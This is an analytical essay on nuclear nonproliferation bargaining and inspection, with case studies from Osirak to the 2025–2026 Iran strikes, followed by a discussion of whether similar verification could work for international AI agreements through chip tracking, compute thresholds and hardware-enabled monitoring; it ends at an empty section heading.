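Suppose two neighbours, A and B, can each build a nuclear weapon or abstain. The best outcome for both is that neither has one, because the weapons are expensive and dangerous. The table gives A's payoffs, and higher numbers are better. B's payoffs are symmetric.

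| | B abstains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 4 | 0 |
| A arms | 3 | 2 |

If A is sure that B will abstain, A abstains too, because abstaining is then worth 4 to A and arming is worth 3. If A is sure that B will arm, A also arms, because arming is then worth 2 and abstaining is worth 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and its outcome depends on what each side believes about the other. Let q be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will arm. Abstaining is worth 4(1 − q) to A on average, and arming is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q, so A abstains only if q is below one third. If each government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other will arm, both arm, even though both would be better off if neither did.

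Inspection can prevent this by lowering q, since a clean report makes it less likely that B is arming. It also gives A warning. If inspectors catch B's programme early enough for A to start its own, A ends up with 2 instead of 0. Where w is the chance of such a warning, A abstains as long as

1 − q > 2q(1 − w)

If w is 0.75, A can tolerate a chance of up to two in three that B will arm. Inspectors don't have to prove that B isn't arming, as long as A can expect to find out in time if it is.

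Some leaders have described their choice in much this way. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons quite easily but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got them. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. Brazil and Argentina dealt with their doubts about each other by setting up a joint agency in 1991 that sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear plants.

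Erlander's remark comes from *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008). The paper nonetheless models regional rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by arming whatever the other does. A state that arms alone gains z − c, where z is the intensity of the rivalry and c is the cost of the weapons. It loses z if only its neighbour arms, and c if both do. Suppose z is 5 and c is 2. If the neighbour doesn't arm, the state gains 3 by arming and nothing by holding back. If the neighbour does arm, the state loses 2 by arming and 5 by holding back.

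In that case, reassuring a state about its neighbour won't stop it from arming. Outside powers have to offer rewards for abstaining and threaten sanctions for arming that are together worth at least z − c, or 3. A state might also take the reward and cheat. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty and the forfeited reward together have to be worth 6.

Verdier uses the model to explain why states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on different terms. Mexico and Senegal had no dangerous rivals and joined for what the treaty itself offered. To get South Korea and Taiwan to join, the United States also had to offer them protection and threaten them. For Israel, India and Pakistan, forgoing nuclear weapons would have meant a loss too great for anyone to make up.

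This sorting is persuasive, but in Verdier's payoffs a state's choice never depends on what its neighbour does, whereas Erlander said Sweden's choice did. Both kinds of rivalry probably exist. The ban eases the Swedish kind at little expense, but it works in the other kind only while a great power is willing to keep paying and threatening.

A regional nonproliferation bargain can also fail because one neighbour already has nuclear weapons, as happened in South Asia. From the late 1970s, Pakistan offered to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if India did so at the same time. India refused, partly because the treaty let China keep its weapons, and Pakistan's offer could not reassure India about China. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed before the end of the month.

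### The race among existing holders

The treaty did little to slow the superpowers' arms race. The table gives the number of warheads in each stockpile to the nearest thousand, excluding retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. The American figures come from the US government, and the Soviet and Russian figures are estimates by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
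|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19,000 | 2,000 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 12,000 |
| 1980 | 24,000 | 31,000 |
| 1990 | 21,000 | 33,000 |
| 2000 | 11,000 | 12,000 |
| 2010 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2020 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and 55,000 ten years later. The Soviet Union accounted for all of the increase. The American total fell as the armed forces retired short-range weapons, but the number of long-range American warheads grew because in 1970 the United States began to deploy Minuteman missiles that carried three warheads each. The deep cuts came after 1986, with the end of the Cold War and separate treaties between the two governments.

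The ban may have helped those treaties indirectly. In the arms talks of the 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted compensation for the small British and French arsenals. Agreement would have been much harder if West Germany and Japan had also had nuclear weapons to count. The ban limits how many pairs of rivals face each other with nuclear weapons, but leaves states that already have them to restrain their own arms races.

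### Israel's strike on Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel had never joined, and the reactor was subject to international inspection. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs, and that Israel had to act before it started up because bombing it once it was running could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

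Those who think the raid slowed Iraq point out that Iraq lost a possible source of plutonium, that France never rebuilt the reactor, and that the country still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, thanked the former commander of the Israeli air force for making it easier.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor spurred Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. In this account, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no organised effort to build one. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French engineers and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. After the raid, Saddam Hussein set up a secret programme to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist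 who later defected, said that the programme's staff grew from about 500 to 7,000.

Both sides can be partly right, since the raid removed equipment and strengthened Iraq's will to replace it. Iraq then chose slow methods, which is some evidence that the raid delayed its programme. But Iraq also hid its work, and inspectors who visited its declared sites throughout the 1980s did not find the secret programme. Neighbours who relied on the inspectors' reports would have been wrongly reassured.

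Bombing doesn't always have this effect. Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret in 2007, and Syria does not seem to have tried to build another before its civil war began in 2011.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States struck three of them on June 22. Both countries argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a nuclear weapon (Murphy, 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

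Iran could be very close to a bomb without having decided to build one. It had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which by an IAEA yardstick was enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Weapons use uranium enriched to roughly 90 percent, but almost all the work of enrichment is done by 60 percent. Natural uranium contains about 139 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. At 60 percent, it contains fewer than one.

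The attack also stopped an inspection. On June 12 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but the bombing began first, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. They agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the deal in November, on the day the agency's board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran wrote in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency says Iran's obligations can't be suspended under any circumstances.

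### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met three times in February 2026. They disagreed about whether Iran could keep enriching uranium and whether a deal should cover its missiles. On February 28, two days after the third meeting, the United States and Israel began a much larger attack and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

President Trump's stated aims were to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, to destroy its missiles and navy, and to weaken the armed groups it supports abroad. He also urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Israel's stated aims also included regime change and hitting the nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026).

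CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* found that Iran had made no significant effort to restore its main sites since the previous June, although Trump said that it had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. On March 2, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that "we don't see a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*.

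It is doubtful how far this war enforced the ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. Vice President JD Vance said in September that its first purpose was to ensure that Iran never got a nuclear weapon. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) notes that the 13 categories of targets the American military listed in April did not include nuclear facilities. The 2025 strikes had left few valuable nuclear targets, which may explain the omission but also makes it harder to defend the second attack as a response to a new nuclear danger.

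By April 7 the war had killed 3,636 people in Iran, including 1,701 civilians. Iran attacked American bases and Gulf states and almost closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. On June 17 Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons, but they left enrichment and Iran's uranium stock to later talks. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes the memorandum as the end of the war, but American strikes resumed nine days later, and the two countries were exchanging fire again in September. In November Trump said that the United States didn't need a deal. Vance has since met Qatari and Emirati officials to explore ways to end the conflict.

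### What is known of Iran's programme now

The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where the enriched uranium is. The IAEA and Western governments believe most of it survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Diplomats think much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite images show regular traffic at the entrance.

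Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the IAEA's only inspections last quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. It also lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, long before the bombing, so it doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has left.

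A government could still judge the trade worthwhile, because uranium in a tunnel isn't a bomb, and Iran would need working centrifuges to enrich it further. But its neighbours can no longer rely on inspectors for warning, so the chance w in the example has fallen sharply. The Arms Control Association's *Renewed U.S. Military Attacks on Iran Not Justified on Nonproliferation Grounds* (2026), an expert statement issued eight days before the February attack, warned that another strike would damage efforts to get inspectors back into the bombed sites.

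CSIS also warns of a danger that did not exist before the strikes. If Iran's atomic energy organisation collapsed, its scientists might sell their skills to other countries or armed groups.

### The last months before a bomb

A state that tries to break the ban is most likely to be attacked when it is close to success. Preventive war is most tempting when power is about to shift suddenly, and few shifts are as sudden as the one caused by a first nuclear weapon. An opponent willing to use force wants to attack before the weapon is ready, when it risks conventional retaliation, because if it waits it may lose a city.

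The target can also anticipate an attack, which gives it a reason to hide its work and finish quickly, and its opponents watch for signs of both. A deal could end the danger by moving the target further from a bomb, which is why American negotiators want Iran's enriched uranium out of the country. Iran refuses to let it go, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Giving up the uranium would be hard to reverse, whereas the United States could resume bombing at any time, and attacks cut short negotiations in both 2025 and 2026.

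North Korea got through this period without being bombed. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered striking the reactor at Yongbyon, where North Korea could make plutonium. The Pentagon expected a war to kill huge numbers of people, because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul and its millions of inhabitants. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and a deal that October froze the reactor. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb on October 9, 2006. Researchers now estimate that it has about 50 warheads.

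Force was thus hardest to use against a country that could do terrible damage without nuclear weapons. Other governments treated North Korea more carefully after it had the bomb, and Trump met its leader, Kim Jong Un, three times. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow the country's leader. North Korean officials said at the time that Libya had been tricked into disarming. Iran stopped short of a bomb and has been attacked twice.

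Attacks on nuclear programs probably discourage states that are far from a bomb and hurry those that are near, although there have been too few cases to be sure. Iraq, Syria and Iran were all bombed before they had a weapon, so a government that has barely started might decide that the attempt is too dangerous. One that already has most of what it needs might decide to finish building a weapon.

Rivalry among the great powers makes peaceful enforcement harder, so enforcement relies more on force. Petrovics describes how Russia and China used to support sanctions on North Korea and Iran but now protect both countries. Russia needed weapons from them for its war in Ukraine, and Iran became one of China's main oil suppliers.

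### Nuclear hedging

Some states keep the means to build a nuclear bomb quickly without building one. This is called nuclear hedging, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it. Japan is the usual example. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the roughly 8.6 tonnes held in Japan would be enough for about a thousand, though turning it into working weapons would take time.

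When a state hedges by shortening the time it would need to build a bomb, inspections reassure its rivals less, even if it never cheats. If a state needs five years to build a bomb, inspectors who visit every few months can give its rivals years of notice. A state that needs only a few weeks might start the day after one visit and finish before the next.

A can restore the balance by hedging too, since being second matters less if A can catch up within weeks. In calm times, two neighbours that both hedge might feel safe enough not to build bombs. In a crisis, though, each would be tempted to start building first to avoid even a few weeks of exposure.

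In *Influence without Arms* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues that the ability to build a bomb can by itself deter some attacks but can also provoke them. The clearest evidence of provocation is Iran, whose enriched uranium alarmed Israel and the United States but gave Iran nothing to retaliate with. Japan has caused much less alarm, despite regular complaints from China, because inspectors have wide access and Japan has less need for a bomb when the United States has promised to protect it.

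The United States has changed its policy on hedging for at least one ally. In the 1970s it kept South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant, but in November 2025 it said it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civilian use. South Korea wants fuel for its reactors, but enrichment and reprocessing plants would also shorten its path to a bomb.

### Strain on the treaty since 2025

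Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, write that the expiry of New START in February 2026 left nuclear arsenals without enforceable limits for the first time since the 1970s. According to Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Washington and Moscow reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. That period would have ended in August.

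A three-way nuclear arms race is harder to settle than the old two-way race. China is projected to have 1,500 warheads by 2035, close to the 1,550 that New START let the United States and Russia each deploy. If all three countries had 1,500, each would face a combined 3,000. If each insisted on having as many as the other two combined, they could all get their way only by having none.

Petrovics expects such a race to push more states towards nuclear weapons. Resentment at broken promises of disarmament could contribute, though Scheinman found little evidence for this. Doubt among American allies is a more plausible cause. They forgo nuclear weapons partly because the United States promises to defend them, and if China had far more warheads, they could more easily doubt that an American president would risk Los Angeles to defend Seoul. An American build-up might reassure these allies, so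 larger arsenals could also discourage proliferation.

American allies now talk more openly about getting the bomb. In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. Polls in South Korea regularly find that about 70 percent of people want their country to have its own. However, no ally is known to have started a weapons programme, and such talk can serve other purposes, such as seeking stronger American protection. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said that the country might build nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. Three months later the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

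Some American partners in the Middle East are seeking protection from other countries. In August 2026, Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed a defence agreement with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. An analyst cited by the Congressional Research Service doubts that the three can deter attacks without direct American involvement. If the agreement did make the Saudi government feel safe, the government would have less reason to want its own bomb, but it would be relying on a country that has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

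## Why rivals seldom agree to limit the technology they compete in

Suppose two rivals each spend $100 billion a year on arms to keep up with the other. If both agreed to spend half as much, each would save $50 billion and neither would fall behind. Yet such agreements are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts the cost of the world's armed forces in 2016 at about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 percent of world output, and most of that arming took place without agreed limits.

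Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to limits because inspection good enough to catch cheating may also show the inspecting state how to attack. This is the transparency-security trade-off. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, which Coe and Vaynman consider incomplete because a state could prove it was keeping its word by letting the other side's inspectors go wherever they liked. The trade-off would explain why states refuse to do this even though an agreement would save them so much.

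### The condition for a deal without inspectors

In the model, state A watches state B, which might arm, and the two divide something worth 1 in every period. A either offers B a share or ends the bargaining with a costly step, such as war, sabotage or an arms build-up of its own. B can secretly try to acquire new arms, and if it succeeds, A has to offer it better terms from then on. Without a deal, B tries to arm, and A may respond with war or an arms race.

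In a deal, B does not arm and A gives it a larger share than its present strength would win. If A catches B arming, the deal ends. When A has only its own spies and satellites to rely on, a deal is possible if

d[L + t(1 − L)]S ≥ −k + dL(W − V)

Here d is the value of the next period relative to this one, L is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a period, and t is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by having a deal, and also the most A can offer B as a reward. The cost to B of an attempt to arm is k. W is what B can expect once it has the new arms, and V is what it can expect if A catches it and the deal ends. The left side is the reward B would lose, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat.

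Suppose d is 0.95, L is 0.1, k is 0.05, S is 1 and W − V is 4. The right side is then 0.33 and the left side is 0.095 + 0.855t, so A needs a chance t of at least 27.5 percent of catching B in each period. If B is more skilled and L is 0.2, A needs a chance of about 68 percent. If L stays at 0.1 but the new arms are worth only half as much to B, a 5 percent chance is enough.

A ban needs closer monitoring than a cap, because a few hidden warheads matter far more when the limit is zero than when each side may have a hundred. The ban on new nuclear states has outlasted the caps on American and Russian arsenals, even though this difference should make it easier for rivals to cap a weapon they both have than to keep other states from getting it. One reason is that states without the bomb have let inspectors in.

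### How inspections can wreck a deal

If A's spies can't reliably tell whether B is arming, B can open its facilities to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned whether B was arming and nothing else, some deal would always be possible, even if B could build a decisive weapon quickly. With good enough inspection, A would know at once and be no worse off than without a deal. Fear of cheating alone therefore can't explain why rivals seldom agree.

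But inspectors learn other things, such as where the air defences are. A deal with inspections also has to satisfy a second condition:

P + LW + (1 − L)V − k/d ≤ 1/(1 − d)

P is what A could get by attacking or racing after its inspectors have done their work. The rest of the left side is what B could get by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. If the two add up to more than the total value available, which is 20 when d is 0.95, no way of dividing that value will keep both sides in the deal.

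Suppose conflict would give A 15, give B 4 and destroy 1, and new arms would raise B's 4 to 8. The deal then survives only if P is no more than about 15.65. If inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would raise A's share from conflict to 16, B could not trust A to leave it alone and would keep the inspectors out. Less thorough inspections would not reassure A.

A state's refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence that it is hiding a weapon. The online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* includes an extreme case in which everyone already knows that a state is arming. The state still does better by refusing inspections, because openness would weaken it in a war.

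### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, and its attempt to build nuclear ones, under UN inspection. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors mainly to protect himself. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had good reason to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the visits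 Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

The United States could not have relied on its own intelligence instead. It missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and it learned of most of the biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

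Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The first claim is persuasive, but the second is doubtful. Inspectors returned in late 2002 and entered a presidential palace that December. Their chief, Hans Blix, reported in January that Iraq had given them access to every site they wanted to inspect, and the United States invaded two months later. Coe and Vaynman could reply that Iraq gave this access under threat of invasion and might soon have withdrawn it.

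### Battleships, bombers and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory could switch from making airliners to making bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly.

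Inspectors could have checked whether states were keeping to arms limits, as the Allies had done in Germany after the First World War. But an inspection of Britain would have revealed that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Britain had promised in 1925 to help defend France against Germany, and the French would have seen how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

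During the Cold War, the superpowers often used satellites instead of inspectors to check compliance with arms limits. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but by 1972 satellites had improved enough for the two sides to agree on limits without inspections. Both sides' intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor in the 1980s because their launchers could move overnight. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American weapons plants on the same terms.

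The 1987 treaty that eliminated these missiles relied on more limited inspections. The United States had devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also come to think that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, and officials in each wrote about the trade-off at the time, which is good evidence that it mattered. But an official who dislikes a deal for other reasons can use secrecy as an excuse, as the Soviet generals apparently did, so the documents may overstate how decisive the trade-off was.

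### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe used two properties to explain why, and Hickey (2024) applies them to AI in *The GPT Dilemma*. One is distinguishability, or how easily other states can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship has guns and armour that no freighter has, but a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely.

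Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes each inspection more damaging to the inspected state because the inspector can learn more. For example, an inspector checking a limit on armed drones might visit a factory that also makes surveillance and commercial drones, and learn about all of them.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies by these two properties. Several changed category as they developed, which makes 29 cases.

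| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that rely on spying or on restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

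Long-range missiles moved from the bottom left of the table to the top left. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the end of the decade it was putting missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. This suggests that the 1972 agreement was partly due to changes in the missiles, as well as to better satellites.

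Weapons in space became harder to limit as spacecraft gained more uses. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspection, because satellites then did only a few things and American intelligence could tell them apart. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the Americans could not find a good way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

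Biotechnology is the only technology in the bottom right of the table that has an arms control treaty, and that treaty has no inspectors. Agreements on conventional weapons, which are mostly in the top right, restrict what inspectors can see. For instance, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go.

Another possible explanation for this pattern is that technologies with many uses are valuable, so states may refuse to limit them regardless of what inspectors might discover. The records of the anti-satellite talks provide some evidence that inspections did matter. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to verify a ban would reveal too much about American satellites. But this evidence covers only one technology, and the top left of the table contains only two cases.

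### Where nuclear technology and AI fall

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about tanks or warships. When West Germany negotiated over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they did not mention wider military secrets. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. States could therefore combine controls on the supply of nuclear technology with inspections that buyers accepted.

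The 2015 agreement with Iran shows a limit to the monitoring that states will accept. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives of the kind a nuclear bomb needs. Coe and Vaynman point out that access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets for a later attack. Since the strikes of 2025, the same worry applies to the nuclear sites, because telling inspectors where the uranium is might also reveal its location to states that would bomb it.

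Military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI, and the technology has many uses. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, follows AI through four stages and finds this difficulty at each. The same data and chips serve civilian and military projects. A model trained to help with medical diagnosis could also help sort battlefield casualties. Companies can adapt a customer service system for intelligence analysis, and a finished system can move to a military user with little visible change. Vaynman and Volpe likewise expect agreements on military AI to fail, even if states come to want them.

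Inspection is especially awkward for a government trying to keep a lead. An inspector who copied an AI model's weights would have the whole product, whereas a nuclear inspector can't carry away a reactor. If the United States admitted Chinese inspectors, it would be giving them access to the technology that its controls on frontier AI are meant to keep from China. Export controls avoid this problem because they don't require access to Chinese data centres or China's consent. That may be one reason governments use them when they can't reach an agreement, although they leave the rival free to keep developing the technology.

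The savings from a deal may also be smaller for AI. Coe and Vaynman treat arming as a pure loss, which is roughly right for missiles. They mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, but would have had to give up civilian cars and lorries. A cap on every large AI model would likewise restrict civilian uses.

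A joint nonproliferation control on AI might need much less inspection. If the United States and China both wanted to keep criminals from getting a model that can attack power grids, each could police its own companies. Each could also check the other by testing the models that reach the market, without visiting data centres or learning what the other government was building for itself.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with a technology rather than what they have. The drawback is that others learn of a violation only after the harm is done. Trump and Xi reached an understanding of this kind in November 2026, that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

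### Whether inspectors could count chips

Hickey finds computing power the most promising of the inputs to an AI model for telling uses apart. Many proposals for AI treaties go further and treat chips like enriched uranium and plutonium, which inspectors weigh and track. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, identifies four similarities: chips and nuclear materials both have civilian and military uses, require heavy investment, come in measurable quantities and depend on a few suppliers.

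The differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter at least as much as the similarities. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation monitors at borders can't detect them. Anyone who obtains a finished AI model can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. The IAEA can keep using its figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium for decades, but a similar figure for chips would soon be out of date because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI. Even a perfect count of chips would show only how much computing power a state had, not what the state used it for, because the same chips can switch between civilian and military work at any time.

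*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Locating the chips is harder than tracing their owners. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15 percent of them, though it looked only for the largest sites.

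A data centre with 10,000 chips of the H100 class draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which look odd on a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or hospital, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is trying to hide them. They also concede that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

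How long a hidden site would need to break an agreement depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit AI training runs above a set number of operations: one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. An H100 chip working at 40 percent of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A hidden site with 1,000 of these chips would pass 10^24 in a month. One with 10,000 would pass 10^25 in a month but would need eight years to reach 10^27, and even one with 100,000 would need nearly ten months.

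An agreement might therefore be enforceable now, but only with a high limit. But as methods improve, a high limit permits increasingly dangerous models, and lowering it would make violations harder to detect. DeepSeek's V3, released in 2024, needed only about a fifth as many chips as satellites can reliably detect.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because nearly all of them depend on ASML, TSMC and three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at a few dozen plants could record every chip as it was made. But the United States also uses these chokepoints to hold China back, which conflicts with using them to monitor an agreement. If frontier controls push China into building its own supply chain, inspectors will have many more plants to watch, and there will be no easy way to stop production. The controls also complicate the initial count of existing chips, because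 a Chinese declaration of every chip in the country would include the smuggled ones. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for them.

### What the hardware can prove

Researchers are trying to get around the trade-off as the missile sensor did, with devices that report only whether a state is keeping its word. The simplest idea is to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years.

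*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using such checks first to enforce American export rules, which would also test them for a later treaty. The checks aren't invasive, as on-site inspections are, but they can only detect violations, not stop them. The history of Iraq suggests that a register of every chip's location could also serve as a list of targets, so China might hesitate to give one to a country where people openly discuss sabotaging rival AI projects.

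Checking what chips are doing is much harder. In one scheme, the developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, and an inspector later reruns a few segments of the training on a computer both sides trust to see whether the results match. In another, a counter on each chip records how many operations it has done. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The counters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. All this depends on chipmaking staying concentrated, and Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode between about 2032 and 2036.

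Both sides would also have to trust the devices. China knows that the United States could hide a back door in a chip it designed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that would report on what the chip does. The rivals could design this processor together. If they didn't trust each other enough to do that, each could supply its own, and the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed.

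Inspectors could check for tampering at the factory by taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had slipped in 1,000 rigged devices, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. With 5,000 rigged devices, it would be over 99 percent. These checks would help against a government trying to train a large model in secret, which would need thousands of rigged devices, but would do little to prevent theft, since a single compromised device might be enough to extract a finished model.

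*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to monitor the cable that connects a whole cluster to the outside world, which avoids the question of whose chips to trust. This method doesn't cover undeclared clusters. Developers can also spread training over many small sites. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether training this way can produce models as good as the best ones.

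Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the comparison fails, because it shows which nuclear methods won't carry over. Critics often object that the two are too different for one to guide policy on the other, but some lessons hold despite the differences. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's work on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex devices took close cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Helping a rival make its AI safer could run into the same difficulty.

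### When politics opens the way

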